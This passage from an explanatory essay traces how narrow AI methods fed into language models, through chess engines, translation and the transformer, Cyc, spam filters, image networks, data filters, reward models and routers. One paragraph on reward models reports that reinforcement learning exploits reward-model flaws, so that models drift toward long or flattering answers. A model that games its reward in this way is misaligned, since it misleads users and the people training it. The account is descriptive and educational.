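The gap of about 1,400 points between Stockfish and Gemini is approximate because their ratings are on different scales. Gemini's rating is also based on just 13 games, so it is uncertain by about 200 points either way, but no plausible correction would close the gap. By the site's own conversion, Gemini would have an official international rating of about 2130, the level of a strong club player. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* stated that no language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words, and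 named o3 as the best, but this was out of date by the end of the year.

Progress has been uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no reasoning before it answers, has a rating of 1643. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort has 378, lower than the 400 of a program that moves at random. GPT-5.5 is far more capable at almost everything else, so chess strength must depend on something other than general ability, perhaps on how many chess games were in the training text. The models also still make illegal moves, which even the simplest chess program never does. Claude Fable 5.2's first attempt at a move is legal 98.2% of the time, which gives it only about a 48% chance of playing a 40-move game without attempting an illegal move.

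Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* attributes the difference to Stockfish evaluating millions of positions a second, while language models use pattern recognition to reduce the number of moves they consider. In practice the gap hardly matters to a user, because an assistant that can run programs can start Stockfish and copy its moves. Both competitions excluded this to measure the models themselves, but it is the easiest kind of carry-over, in which the general system calls the narrow one without changing it.

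### A chess network inside a language model

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a model that joins the network of Leela, a narrow chess system, to a small language model with no special knowledge of chess. Leela's network processes the position, and connecting layers pass what it computes to the language model, which writes out a move and the reasons for it. At first, the researchers trained only the connecting layers, using questions that ranged from which piece stands on a given square to which pieces could give check several moves later.

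They then used search as AlphaZero had. For each position, the model proposed three promising moves, analysed what would follow each, and combined the results into one explanation of which move was best and why the others were worse. They trained the model to write that explanation directly, without the intermediate analyses. After seven rounds of this, the model's rating for fast games on Lichess had risen from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. Such ratings depend heavily on the set-up, and ChessBenchLLM gives Sol only 1587 at its high setting.

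Most of Queen's strength comes from Leela's network, which it borrows. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), Leela's network alone rates 2987, while Queen without it rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen is a clear example of engineers putting a trained narrow system inside a language model. It beats every general-purpose model at chess, but it is also a specialist. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest the same approach for robotics and for operating computers, but they tested it only on chess. Chess avoids both of the difficulties that made DeepSeek's attempt fail, because a player has only a few dozen legal moves to choose from and Stockfish evaluates positions almost perfectly.

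### The bitter lesson

Sutton drew a general conclusion from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in these fields repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that could use much more computation. These methods won out because computation keeps getting cheaper, while a researcher's knowledge of chess grows far more slowly. According to Sutton, the two kinds of method that seem to scale in this way without limit are search and learning. He concluded that developers should build in only methods for making discoveries, and leave out what people have already discovered.

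If Sutton is right, Deep Blue's 8,000 features should be useful only in chess, while its search should carry over to other problems. This is roughly what happened across games. Deep Blue supports his argument less clearly than he suggests, because it combined massive search with a great deal of hand-made chess knowledge, and we cannot tell from its victory which mattered more. AlphaZero is much better evidence, since it had no such knowledge and beat programs that did.

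Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human effort had moved rather than disappeared. He argued that image-recognition networks succeeded because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose a network design for each problem and collect and label the training examples, which he regarded as another way of building in knowledge. He added that the computing power was becoming too expensive for all but very large companies, that chips were improving more slowly, and that a person can often learn from a few examples what a network learns from a vast number. His own lesson was that a solution should be judged by everything it requires, including human ingenuity.

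Within two years, researchers at Google weakened his example of image recognition by showing that a transformer without that built-in design could match or beat the older networks if trained on enough images, as Sutton would have predicted. The objection about cost has held up better. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate its practice games, and only a handful of companies can now afford to train a leading language model.

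DeepSeek's R1-Zero also shifted human effort to a different task. It learned to reason without human demonstrations, but people had to write, collect and filter a large stock of problems whose answers a program can check. This work differs from writing 8,000 chess features because a problem set can train a model in skills that the people who wrote it never spelled out. But such problems are available mainly in mathematics, programming and similar fields, and a developer who wants the same gains in law or medicine first has to find a way to grade answers.

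## Machine translation: how meaning is represented

Search carried over from chess and Go mostly as software that runs around a general-purpose model. Machine translation contributed more directly to the model itself, because researchers first tested the transformer, the network design these models use, on translating English into German and French. A translation program has to represent what a sentence means, or at least enough of it to write the sentence in another language. Researchers changed how programs represent meaning several times, and the latest method suited many tasks besides translation.

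### Rules, then counts

The first programs represented a sentence using dictionary entries and grammatical structure that linguists had written by hand. A rule might turn the French "voiture rouge" (literally "car red") into "red car" by swapping the noun and adjective. In a public demonstration in 1954, IBM and Georgetown University translated about sixty Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules.

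Scaling this up was much harder because rules interacted, most had exceptions, and each new pair of languages needed a new set. Grammar also leaves many words ambiguous. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". To choose the right word for "pen" in another language, a translator has to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen, and the programs of the time had no such knowledge.

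Around 1990, researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and estimated probabilities from paired texts, chiefly the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor, P(e), is the probability that anyone would write the English sentence. The second, P(f | e), is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, which the program estimated from how often words corresponded in the paired texts. If P(f | e) is 0.2 for both "red car" and "car red", but P(e) is one in 100,000 for "red car" and one in 10 million for "car red", the product of the two factors is 100 times higher for "red car". The program therefore chooses "red car" without any rule about adjectives.

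A language model supplies P(e). The narrow translators of the 1990s therefore already contained a primitive form of the component that general-purpose assistants are built on. It used counts of short word sequences, so it could not connect the start of a long sentence with its end. The translators also stored words as unrelated symbols, so their counts for "car" gave them no information about "cars".

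### One list of numbers, then one for each word

Neural translators, which became competitive in 2014, replaced the symbols with embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that recommenders also use. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so a network can apply what it has learned about "car" to "cars". *Discontinuous Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2021) describes the design that Ilya Sutskever and colleagues introduced in 2014. An encoder network reads the source sentence word by word, updating a list of numbers at each step. Then a decoder network writes the translation one word at a time.

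In the original design, the decoder received only the encoder's final list. That list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations of long sentences tended to be poor. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck, also in 2014, with a method called attention. Their encoder kept a separate list for every source word, and the decoder calculated how much weight to give each list before writing each new word.

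These networks were still slow because they were recurrent. Each step needed the result of the one before, so a computer could not process the words of a sentence in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed the recurrence and used only attention to connect words to one another.

### Attention in a three-word sentence

The transformer multiplies each word's list of numbers by three learned grids of weights to obtain three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the word needs from other words, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is what it passes on. Attention combines them as follows:

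Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

In the sentence "Rivers have banks", the network has to update its representation of "banks", which could refer to money or to water. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the query for "banks" is (2, 1, 0, 1). In the values, the first number stands for water and the second for money, although the numbers in a real network rarely have such a clear meaning.

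| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.705 | (4, 0) |
| have | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | (1, 1) |
| banks | (1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.259 | (2, 2) |

The weights come from e³ ≈ 20.1, e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.4, which add up to about 28.5. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

0.705 × (4, 0) + 0.035 × (1, 1) + 0.259 × (2, 2) ≈ (3.4, 0.6).

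The value for "banks" was (2, 2), split equally between water and money. After attention it is (3.4, 0.6), which is mostly water. Bar-Hillel's "pen" needs the same kind of adjustment, based on the word "box".

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where the network can learn. Without the division, the scores of 6, 0 and 4 would give "Rivers" a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.705. With longer keys, the raw scores grow and nearly all the weight can go to one word. Small changes to the network then hardly affect the output, and training stalls.

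The full-sized design repeats this calculation many times. Vaswani and colleagues represented each word as a list of 512 numbers and ran eight attention calculations in parallel, each with its own grids of weights and with keys of 64 numbers. Using one large calculation instead of eight slightly lowered translation quality. Some of the parallel calculations seemed to perform recognisable tasks, and two of them linked the word "its" to the noun it referred to. Each layer follows attention with a small network that processes every word separately, and the encoder and decoder each have six layers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers added numbers that mark each word's position.

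In the decoder, a word may attend only to itself and earlier words, because the later ones do not exist yet when the program is writing. The designers enforce this by setting the scores for later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the example, "have" could draw on "Rivers" but not on "banks".

### Translation and parsing results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on two standard sets of news sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The table compares two sizes of transformer with the two best earlier systems, each of which combined several networks.

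| System | English–German | English–French | Operations to train (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is more convincing than the French one, because the paper also gives the French score as 41.0 in one place, which would put the transformer behind both combined systems. The transformer also needed less computation, which mattered at least as much for what came later. The large model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and the small one beat every earlier German result after twelve hours.

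The paper reports one test outside translation, constituency parsing, in which a program divides a sentence into nested phrases. *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) had already treated parsing as translation by writing the tree of phrases as a string of brackets and labels. Its recurrent network, trained on about 40,000 sentences, scored 88.3 out of 100, while an established parser scored 90.4. The transformer scored 91.3 when trained on the same sentences and 92.7 with about 17 million more that other parsers had labelled. The best specialised parser scored 93.3.

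Vaswani and colleagues had made few adjustments for parsing, so the result was early evidence that the design was not specific to translation. As with AlphaZero, though, only the method was general. The parser was a separate network that they had to train from scratch, and it could not translate.

### GPT-1 and GPT-2

The decoder of a translation system predicts the next word from the source sentence and the words written so far. Without the encoder, it predicts the next word from the earlier words alone, which makes it a language model. In 2018, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built such a model, GPT-1, which kept the transformer's masked attention and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it further on each of twelve language tasks, such as answering exam questions, and it set records on nine. One network could now serve as the starting point for many tasks,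 but researchers still had to retrain it for each.

GPT-2 skipped that step. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, on some 8 million web pages. They gave it tasks as text to continue. For translation, they wrote a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then added a new English sentence and an equals sign, so that the most likely continuation was a French translation of the new sentence.

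| Task, with no training for it | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7%, previous best |
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 of 100 | about 89, best trained system |
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5, best system trained without paired texts |
| Translating English into French (BLEU) | 5 | 41.8, large transformer of 2017 |
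| Answering factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50%, systems that search documents |

Most of these results were poor by the standards of a narrow system. GPT-2's summaries of news articles were also barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. But the French results are surprising because the researchers had deliberately filtered out pages in languages other than English, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. The model still learned to translate a little, because anything that helps it predict the next word lowers the training penalty. Knowing some French helps when a French quotation is followed by its English version.

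Much of the remaining improvement came from making the model larger. GPT-3, a similar design with 175 billion weights, reached 32.6 BLEU from English into French in 2020 and 39.2 in the other direction, again with only examples in its prompt. It also wrote code and did arithmetic without being rebuilt for each task, so it was not narrow by the everyday definition.

The transformer has the strongest of the four outcomes on the yardstick for carry-over, because engineers took a method from a narrow system and built it into the general model itself. They took the design, not a trained translator, and the design alone would not have been enough. The model's breadth came from training on next-word prediction over a huge range of text. A sceptic could also object that a network design is not what Bostrom meant by a representational framework, since his example was the hand-written facts of expert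 systems. A project called Cyc tried to build a general system on such facts.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel's example requires. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, describes it as an effort to "codify all of common sense" in a form machines could interpret. Staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language, and an inference engine combined them to reach conclusions that nobody had entered.

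Good rules save a lot of writing. If Cyc contains 10,000 groups of animals and plants, stating whether each pair overlaps ("no mouse is a moose") would take about 50 million statements. One rule can replace nearly all of these. It says that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to contain the other. But relying on rules makes reasoning harder, because the engine may have to find a chain of hundreds of steps among millions of rules, which is the combinatorial explosion Bostrom describes.

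Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that about 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written rules and facts. The hand-writing was meant to be temporary. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn on its own, by reading texts and running experiments. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but it never reached that point.

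The two sets of figures also allow a rough check on the plan. By 1995, each person-year of work had yielded about 10,000 statements, and the average over the whole project was 15,000. If Cyc had begun to learn by itself, the later figure should have been many times higher. The comparison is imperfect because not everyone on the staff was writing facts and some statements may have come from existing databases.

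Cyc did find users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was selling it. Lucid and the Cleveland Clinic were developing a system that would let doctors ask in ordinary English for patients who had had a bacterial infection after a certain heart operation, and would explain step by step why each patient matched. Clients also included the CIA and Goldman Sachs, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. People had to add knowledge of each client's field, as Lucid did for the clinic, so in use Cyc was a set of narrow applications on a shared knowledge base.

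Liu judges Cyc a failure, while Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. Liu's verdict is hard to dispute if Cyc is judged by its aim of general intelligence. GPT-2 beat the previous best result on a test of ambiguous pronouns designed to require common sense, though nobody had written any common-sense facts into it. Cyc's one remaining advantage over such a model is that a person can read and correct each fact it uses. Stanford Magazine reports that Lenat himself later argued for building an engine like Cyc into language models.

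### Knowledge graphs as an outside source

Knowledge graphs, a simpler kind of hand-built representation, are widely used. They store facts as links between things, such as "Marie Curie – born in – Warsaw", usually with far fewer general rules than Cyc. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, later helped create schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to label facts for search engines. He told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc have affected most people's lives, though he is not a neutral judge. Google has used a knowledge graph since 2012 to show facts beside its search results, and volunteers maintain a free one, Wikidata.

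Developers connect such graphs to language models mainly where facts change often or where users need to trace them, for instance in a company's records of products and suppliers. The graph stays outside the model, and a program looks up the relevant links and adds them to the model's prompt. Correcting a fact in the graph means editing one entry, whereas changing what a model learned in training takes further training.

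Language models can also build knowledge graphs. In GraphRAG, a method that Microsoft published in 2024, a language model extracts people, places and relations from a collection of documents and builds a graph that it later uses. This automates the manual work that limited Cyc, but introduces some wrong entries.

### General-purpose models in translation contests

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual contest in which annotators, many of them professional translators, mark the errors in each translation and usually score it from 0 to 100. In the 2024 contest, the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet won for 9 of 11 language pairs, counting shared wins (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The best system entered by a participant, Unbabel's Tower, won for 8. Tower is also a language model, which Unbabel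 had trained further on translation.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems on harder texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another general-purpose model, came first or joint first among the machines for 14 of 16 language pairs. The table gives the human scores for some translations from English. NLLB, which Meta built only for translation, is a transformer with an encoder and a decoder, like the 2017 original.

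| Into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best entry trained for translation | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 24.1 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 53.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 75.6 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.4 | not scored |

NLLB is very small, with 3.3 billion weights, so its low scores do not prove that its older design is inferior. Specialist systems still won in some cases, as the Chinese row shows. But most participants had used language models, commonly by training them further, so the competitive dedicated translators were mostly general models that people had narrowed to translation. Aidoc and DeepHealth made their scan readers in the same way. The general model Gemini was also expensive, costing the organisers about $251 to translate the main test set, against $32 for GPT-4.1, largely because Gemini generated reasoning text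 before each answer.

Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them, down from 7 of 11 the year before. The contest's reference translations do not get the checking that a published book or a sworn document would, so this does not quite show that machines surpass good translators. The scores can also be odd. For Maasai, the annotators gave Gemini 9.8 out of 100 and the human translator 9.6, but they agreed poorly with one another, so that result is weak evidence of how well either translated.

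Most scores from 2026 come from automatic judges and should be treated with more caution. In the 2025 contest, a system from the Chinese company Tencent led the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges, perhaps because its developers had trained it using similar scoring programs. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports automatic scores for the company Cohere's translation model and competing systems. The paper discloses that its lead author helps to organise the contest.

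| System | Type | WMT26 texts | Following a glossary | Preserving data formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | Language model trained for translation | 83.6 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | General-purpose | 81.6 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| DeepL NextGen | Translation service | 81.4 | 47.8 | 64.5 |
| Google Translate | Translation service | 68.2 | 38.1 | 48.8 |

The ranking on plain translation varies with the test. With a different scoring program and older texts, DeepL came first with 81.8, and Google Translate beat Mistral by 80.8 to 78.3. The gap is much larger in the last two columns, where the user supplies a list of required terms or a web page whose code must be preserved. A model trained to follow instructions has an obvious advantage there, so a general ability improves performance on the narrow task of translation.

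*Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's paper on its newest translation models, compares them with the strongest general-purpose models. Tencent's best model averaged 88.5 across four tests, slightly above Qwen3.8-Max (88.0), the best general-purpose model that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.8. Microsoft's translation service scored 71.1. Tencent's model uses only 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it costs far less to run than the models that beat it. Two language models judged the translations. One of them, a DeepSeek model, also received the highest score (94.1) and may have favoured its own translations.

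Human judges often disagree about how good a translation is. When Tencent had ten annotators score the same translations, the scores for a typical translation had a standard deviation of nearly 16 points. Contests reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of passages, but close rankings remain uncertain.

Contest entries have also merged the narrow and general approaches. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft translations, revise them and vote on the best version in all 23 directions of the 2026 contest. People can also do the revising. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked translations automatically in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. Translations that people had made by correcting a draft came first, while human translations made from scratch ranked in the middle.

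Hand-written rules are still used where there is little text to learn from. The 2026 contest added translation from English into Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists an entry for that language pair built on Apertium, an open-source system of dictionaries and grammar rules.

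## Spam filters and image recognisers: classifiers

Classifiers are the first kind of component on Bostrom's list. Several of the transformer's parts come from image recognition, although its overall design came from translation research. Other classifiers select the text that language models learn from, score their answers during training, and route requests to different models.

### A junk-mail filter on two words

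Early mail programs let users write their own rules for catching junk, but this was tedious, and users had to revise the rules whenever the junk changed. In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, proposed a filter that learns from messages people have already sorted. It records how often each word occurs in junk and in legitimate mail. Suppose that half of a user's mail is junk and that two words occur as follows:

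| Word | Share of junk messages | Share of legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|
| free | 40% | 2% |
| money | 20% | 2% |

Bayes' theorem turns these shares into a probability that a message with both words is junk:

P(junk | words) = P(junk) × P(words | junk) / P(words).

The filter uses a simplified version called naive Bayes, which treats words as independent of one another within each class, so that it can multiply their shares. For junk this gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, and for legitimate mail 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The probability of junk is therefore 0.04 / 0.0402, or about 99.5%. (A full filter also takes account of telling words that are missing.)

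The independence assumption is false. "Free" and "money" often occur together, so the filter partly counts the same evidence twice. Sahami and colleagues did not consider its probabilities very accurate, but the filter can still classify a message correctly as long as the probability falls on the right side of a threshold.

They set the threshold at 99.9%, since users mind losing a real message much more than seeing some junk. That threshold makes sense if losing one legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting one junk message through. The example message, with odds of 200 to 1 that it is junk, would stay in the inbox. A third clue that is five times as common in junk as in legitimate mail, perhaps arrival at night, would raise the odds to 1,000 to 1, just enough to remove it.

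The test used 251 messages that arrived after the training messages. The published percentages imply that 175 were junk and 76 legitimate. Using words alone, the filter caught 165 junk messages but discarded 5 legitimate ones. The researchers then added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other clues, such as the type of address the sender used. The improved filter caught 172 junk messages and discarded no legitimate ones. Because the test included only 76 legitimate messages, the true share of legitimate mail it would discard could still have been as high as about 4%.

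The arithmetic isn't specific to email, but the 20 extra clues are, so a filter for another purpose would need its own. Most of the 20 came from one short brainstorming meeting.

### AlexNet and ResNet

Useful clues are much harder to list for images, because no single pixel indicates a cat. Programmers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures by hand. A convolutional neural network instead learns its detectors in training. It slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the brightness values at each position. A filter with weights of −1 and +1 on two neighbouring pixels gives 0 where the brightness is constant and 0.7 where it jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, so it detects edges. Later layers combine edges into textures, and textures into parts of objects such as wheels or ears.

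This method became dominant after 2012, when *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described the network now called AlexNet. It had 60 million weights and gave a probability to each of 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet ran on graphics processors and used two techniques that were then fairly new. The first, max(0, x), replaces negative values inside the network with zero, which speeds up training. The second, dropout, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

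Researchers then built networks with more layers, which helped only up to a point. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of two depths on 1.28 million images, with and without a change they devised. The table shows how often each network's first guess was wrong.

| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
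| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network also made more mistakes on its own training images, so memorising them does not explain its worse performance. It could have matched the shallower network by copying that network's layers and using the extra ones to pass their input along unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

Residual connections make it easy to find. They add the input of a group of layers to its output:

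y = F(x) + x,

where x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute. If all their weights are zero, plain layers output zero and lose the input, whereas layers with a residual connection pass it on intact. Training then only has to find a useful correction. If the ideal output is 0.72 and the input is 0.70, the layers need to produce 0.02. The connections add no weights to the network. With them, He and colleagues trained networks of up to 152 layers, and a combination of several won the 2015 contest with a five-guess error of 3.57%.

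### From image networks to the transformer

He and colleagues expected their method to work outside vision, and two years later it did. Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection around every attention step and every small network in the transformer, 30 in all. In the sentence "Rivers have banks", the transformer therefore adds the result of attention to what it already had for "banks" and does not replace it. Apart from some rescaling, each word's list of numbers becomes a running total, as *Loopback Transformer* (2026) writes out for networks with ordinary residual connections:

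h = h₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ,

where h₀ is the list at the start and each δ is the update from one step. Engineers are still developing this idea. According to *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), some frontier language models now keep several such totals side by side, with learned rules for mixing them.

The transformer took other techniques from the same line of work. Its small networks used max(0, x), and its designers trained it with dropout and label smoothing, a method from image recognition that discourages a network from putting all its probability on one answer. In their German translation tests, removing dropout lowered the score from 25.8 to 24.6, and removing label smoothing lowered it to 25.3. They did not report a version without residual connections, so the tests do not show how much those contribute. Models from 2026 still use residual connections, which suggests that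 they matter.

All these techniques help train large networks of any kind. The transformer does not use convolution, the image-specific design that Brooks cited in his reply to Sutton. As in chess, the general methods carried over without the knowledge specific to one field.

A language model also ends with the same kind of layer as AlexNet, which turns scores into probabilities over a fixed list. The list had 1,000 categories in AlexNet and about 37,000 word fragments in the English–German transformer. Bostrom noted that many neural networks can be viewed as classifiers, and in this sense a language model is one. But the final layer uses a standard statistical formula that developers didn't need to take from spam filters, so this similarity adds little support to his claim about components.

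### Filters that choose the training text

Developers train language models mostly on web pages, many of which contain advertising, menus or gibberish. For GPT-2, OpenAI relied on human selection, using pages linked from reasonably popular posts on Reddit, a discussion site. For GPT-3, it trained a classifier to find pages that resembled the Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia or books, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

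To find out how much such filters help, Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) trained language models that differed only in their training text. All the text came from a public web archive and had already been filtered for spam with simple rules and had its duplicates removed. The table gives results for models with 1.4 billion weights, averaged over 22 tasks on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 a perfect score.

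| Further filtering | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keeping the pages that other sites link to most | 26.1 |
| Asking a language model whether each page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keeping pages whose wording a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The winner, fastText, is closely related to the spam filter. It scores a page using only its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were examples of good text from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

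The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. Models with 6.9 billion weights scored 41.0 when the filter was trained on these examples, but 35.7 when it was trained to prefer pages like Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of pages also worked better than keeping the top 20%, which scored 38.7. People's judgements of quality were of little use for picking training text. Li and colleagues could not repeat enough runs to measure chance variation properly, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

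*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual procedure for quality filtering as selecting the documents that most resemble a chosen reference set. An accurate, well-written page can therefore score badly because it does not resemble that set.

Penedo and colleagues defined quality as educational value. They had Llama 3, Meta's 70-billion-weight language model, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and told it to look for school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the ratings and ran it on their whole collection, FineWeb. They kept only the pages that scored at least 3, which cut the collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, and called the result FineWeb-Edu.

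They compared the two collections by training a model with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each.

| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 33% | 37% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 46% | 57% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The filter raised the model's lead over guessing by half, from 8 points to 12. But it also left FineWeb-Edu with proportionally less text about business, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on it was worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

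Li and colleagues compared their own collection with FineWeb-Edu by training models of about 7 billion weights on 280 billion tokens. Training on their collection gave a score of 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for FineWeb-Edu. The collections also differ in text extraction and duplicate removal, so the gap is not due to the classifiers alone. FineWeb-Edu is still in use, and *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among the training data for a new model, along with a collection of mathematical pages that another classifier selected.

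These filters help develop the model, but none of them becomes part of the finished version. Their contribution can be measured, unlike that of compilers and spreadsheets.

### Reward models

People can't read the millions of answers that a language model writes during reinforcement learning, so a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences, scores them instead. To train it, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the penalty for each comparison is

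L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r₁ is the score of the answer the person preferred and r₂ is the score of the other.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and a reviewer prefers a list of steps to a vague reply. If the reward model gives the list 2.0 and the vague reply 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The predicted probability of this preference is then σ(1.5), or about 82%, and the penalty is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 18% and the penalty 1.70. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty over many such comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with different units, and a lead of 1.5 here equals about 260 Elo points.

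OpenAI used this method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Reviewers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reward model was not the only cause of this improvement, because OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on answers that people wrote.

A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit its mistakes. If the reward model slightly overrates long or flattering answers, the language model will drift towards giving them, much as spammers drift towards wording that filters miss. Developers usually limit how far the language model may move from its starting point and collect new comparisons as its answers change. In mathematics, they can avoid much of the problem by using a proof checker to supply the reward.

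### Routers

Classifiers also work alongside finished models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined a fast model for most questions with a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router chose between them for each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit wishes such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included users switching models by hand, the answers they preferred, and measured correctness.

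Like a spam filter, a router can make two kinds of mistake. Sending an easy question to the reasoning model wastes time and money, while sending a hard one to the fast model can produce a wrong answer. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing launch. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to merge the models' abilities into one model.

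A router does not clearly match any of the four outcomes in the carry-over yardstick. It is separate software, like an outside tool, but it calls the language model instead of being called by it. The same is true of the safety classifiers that many companies run on users' requests and models' answers to block dangerous material.

### Narrow jobs, general origins

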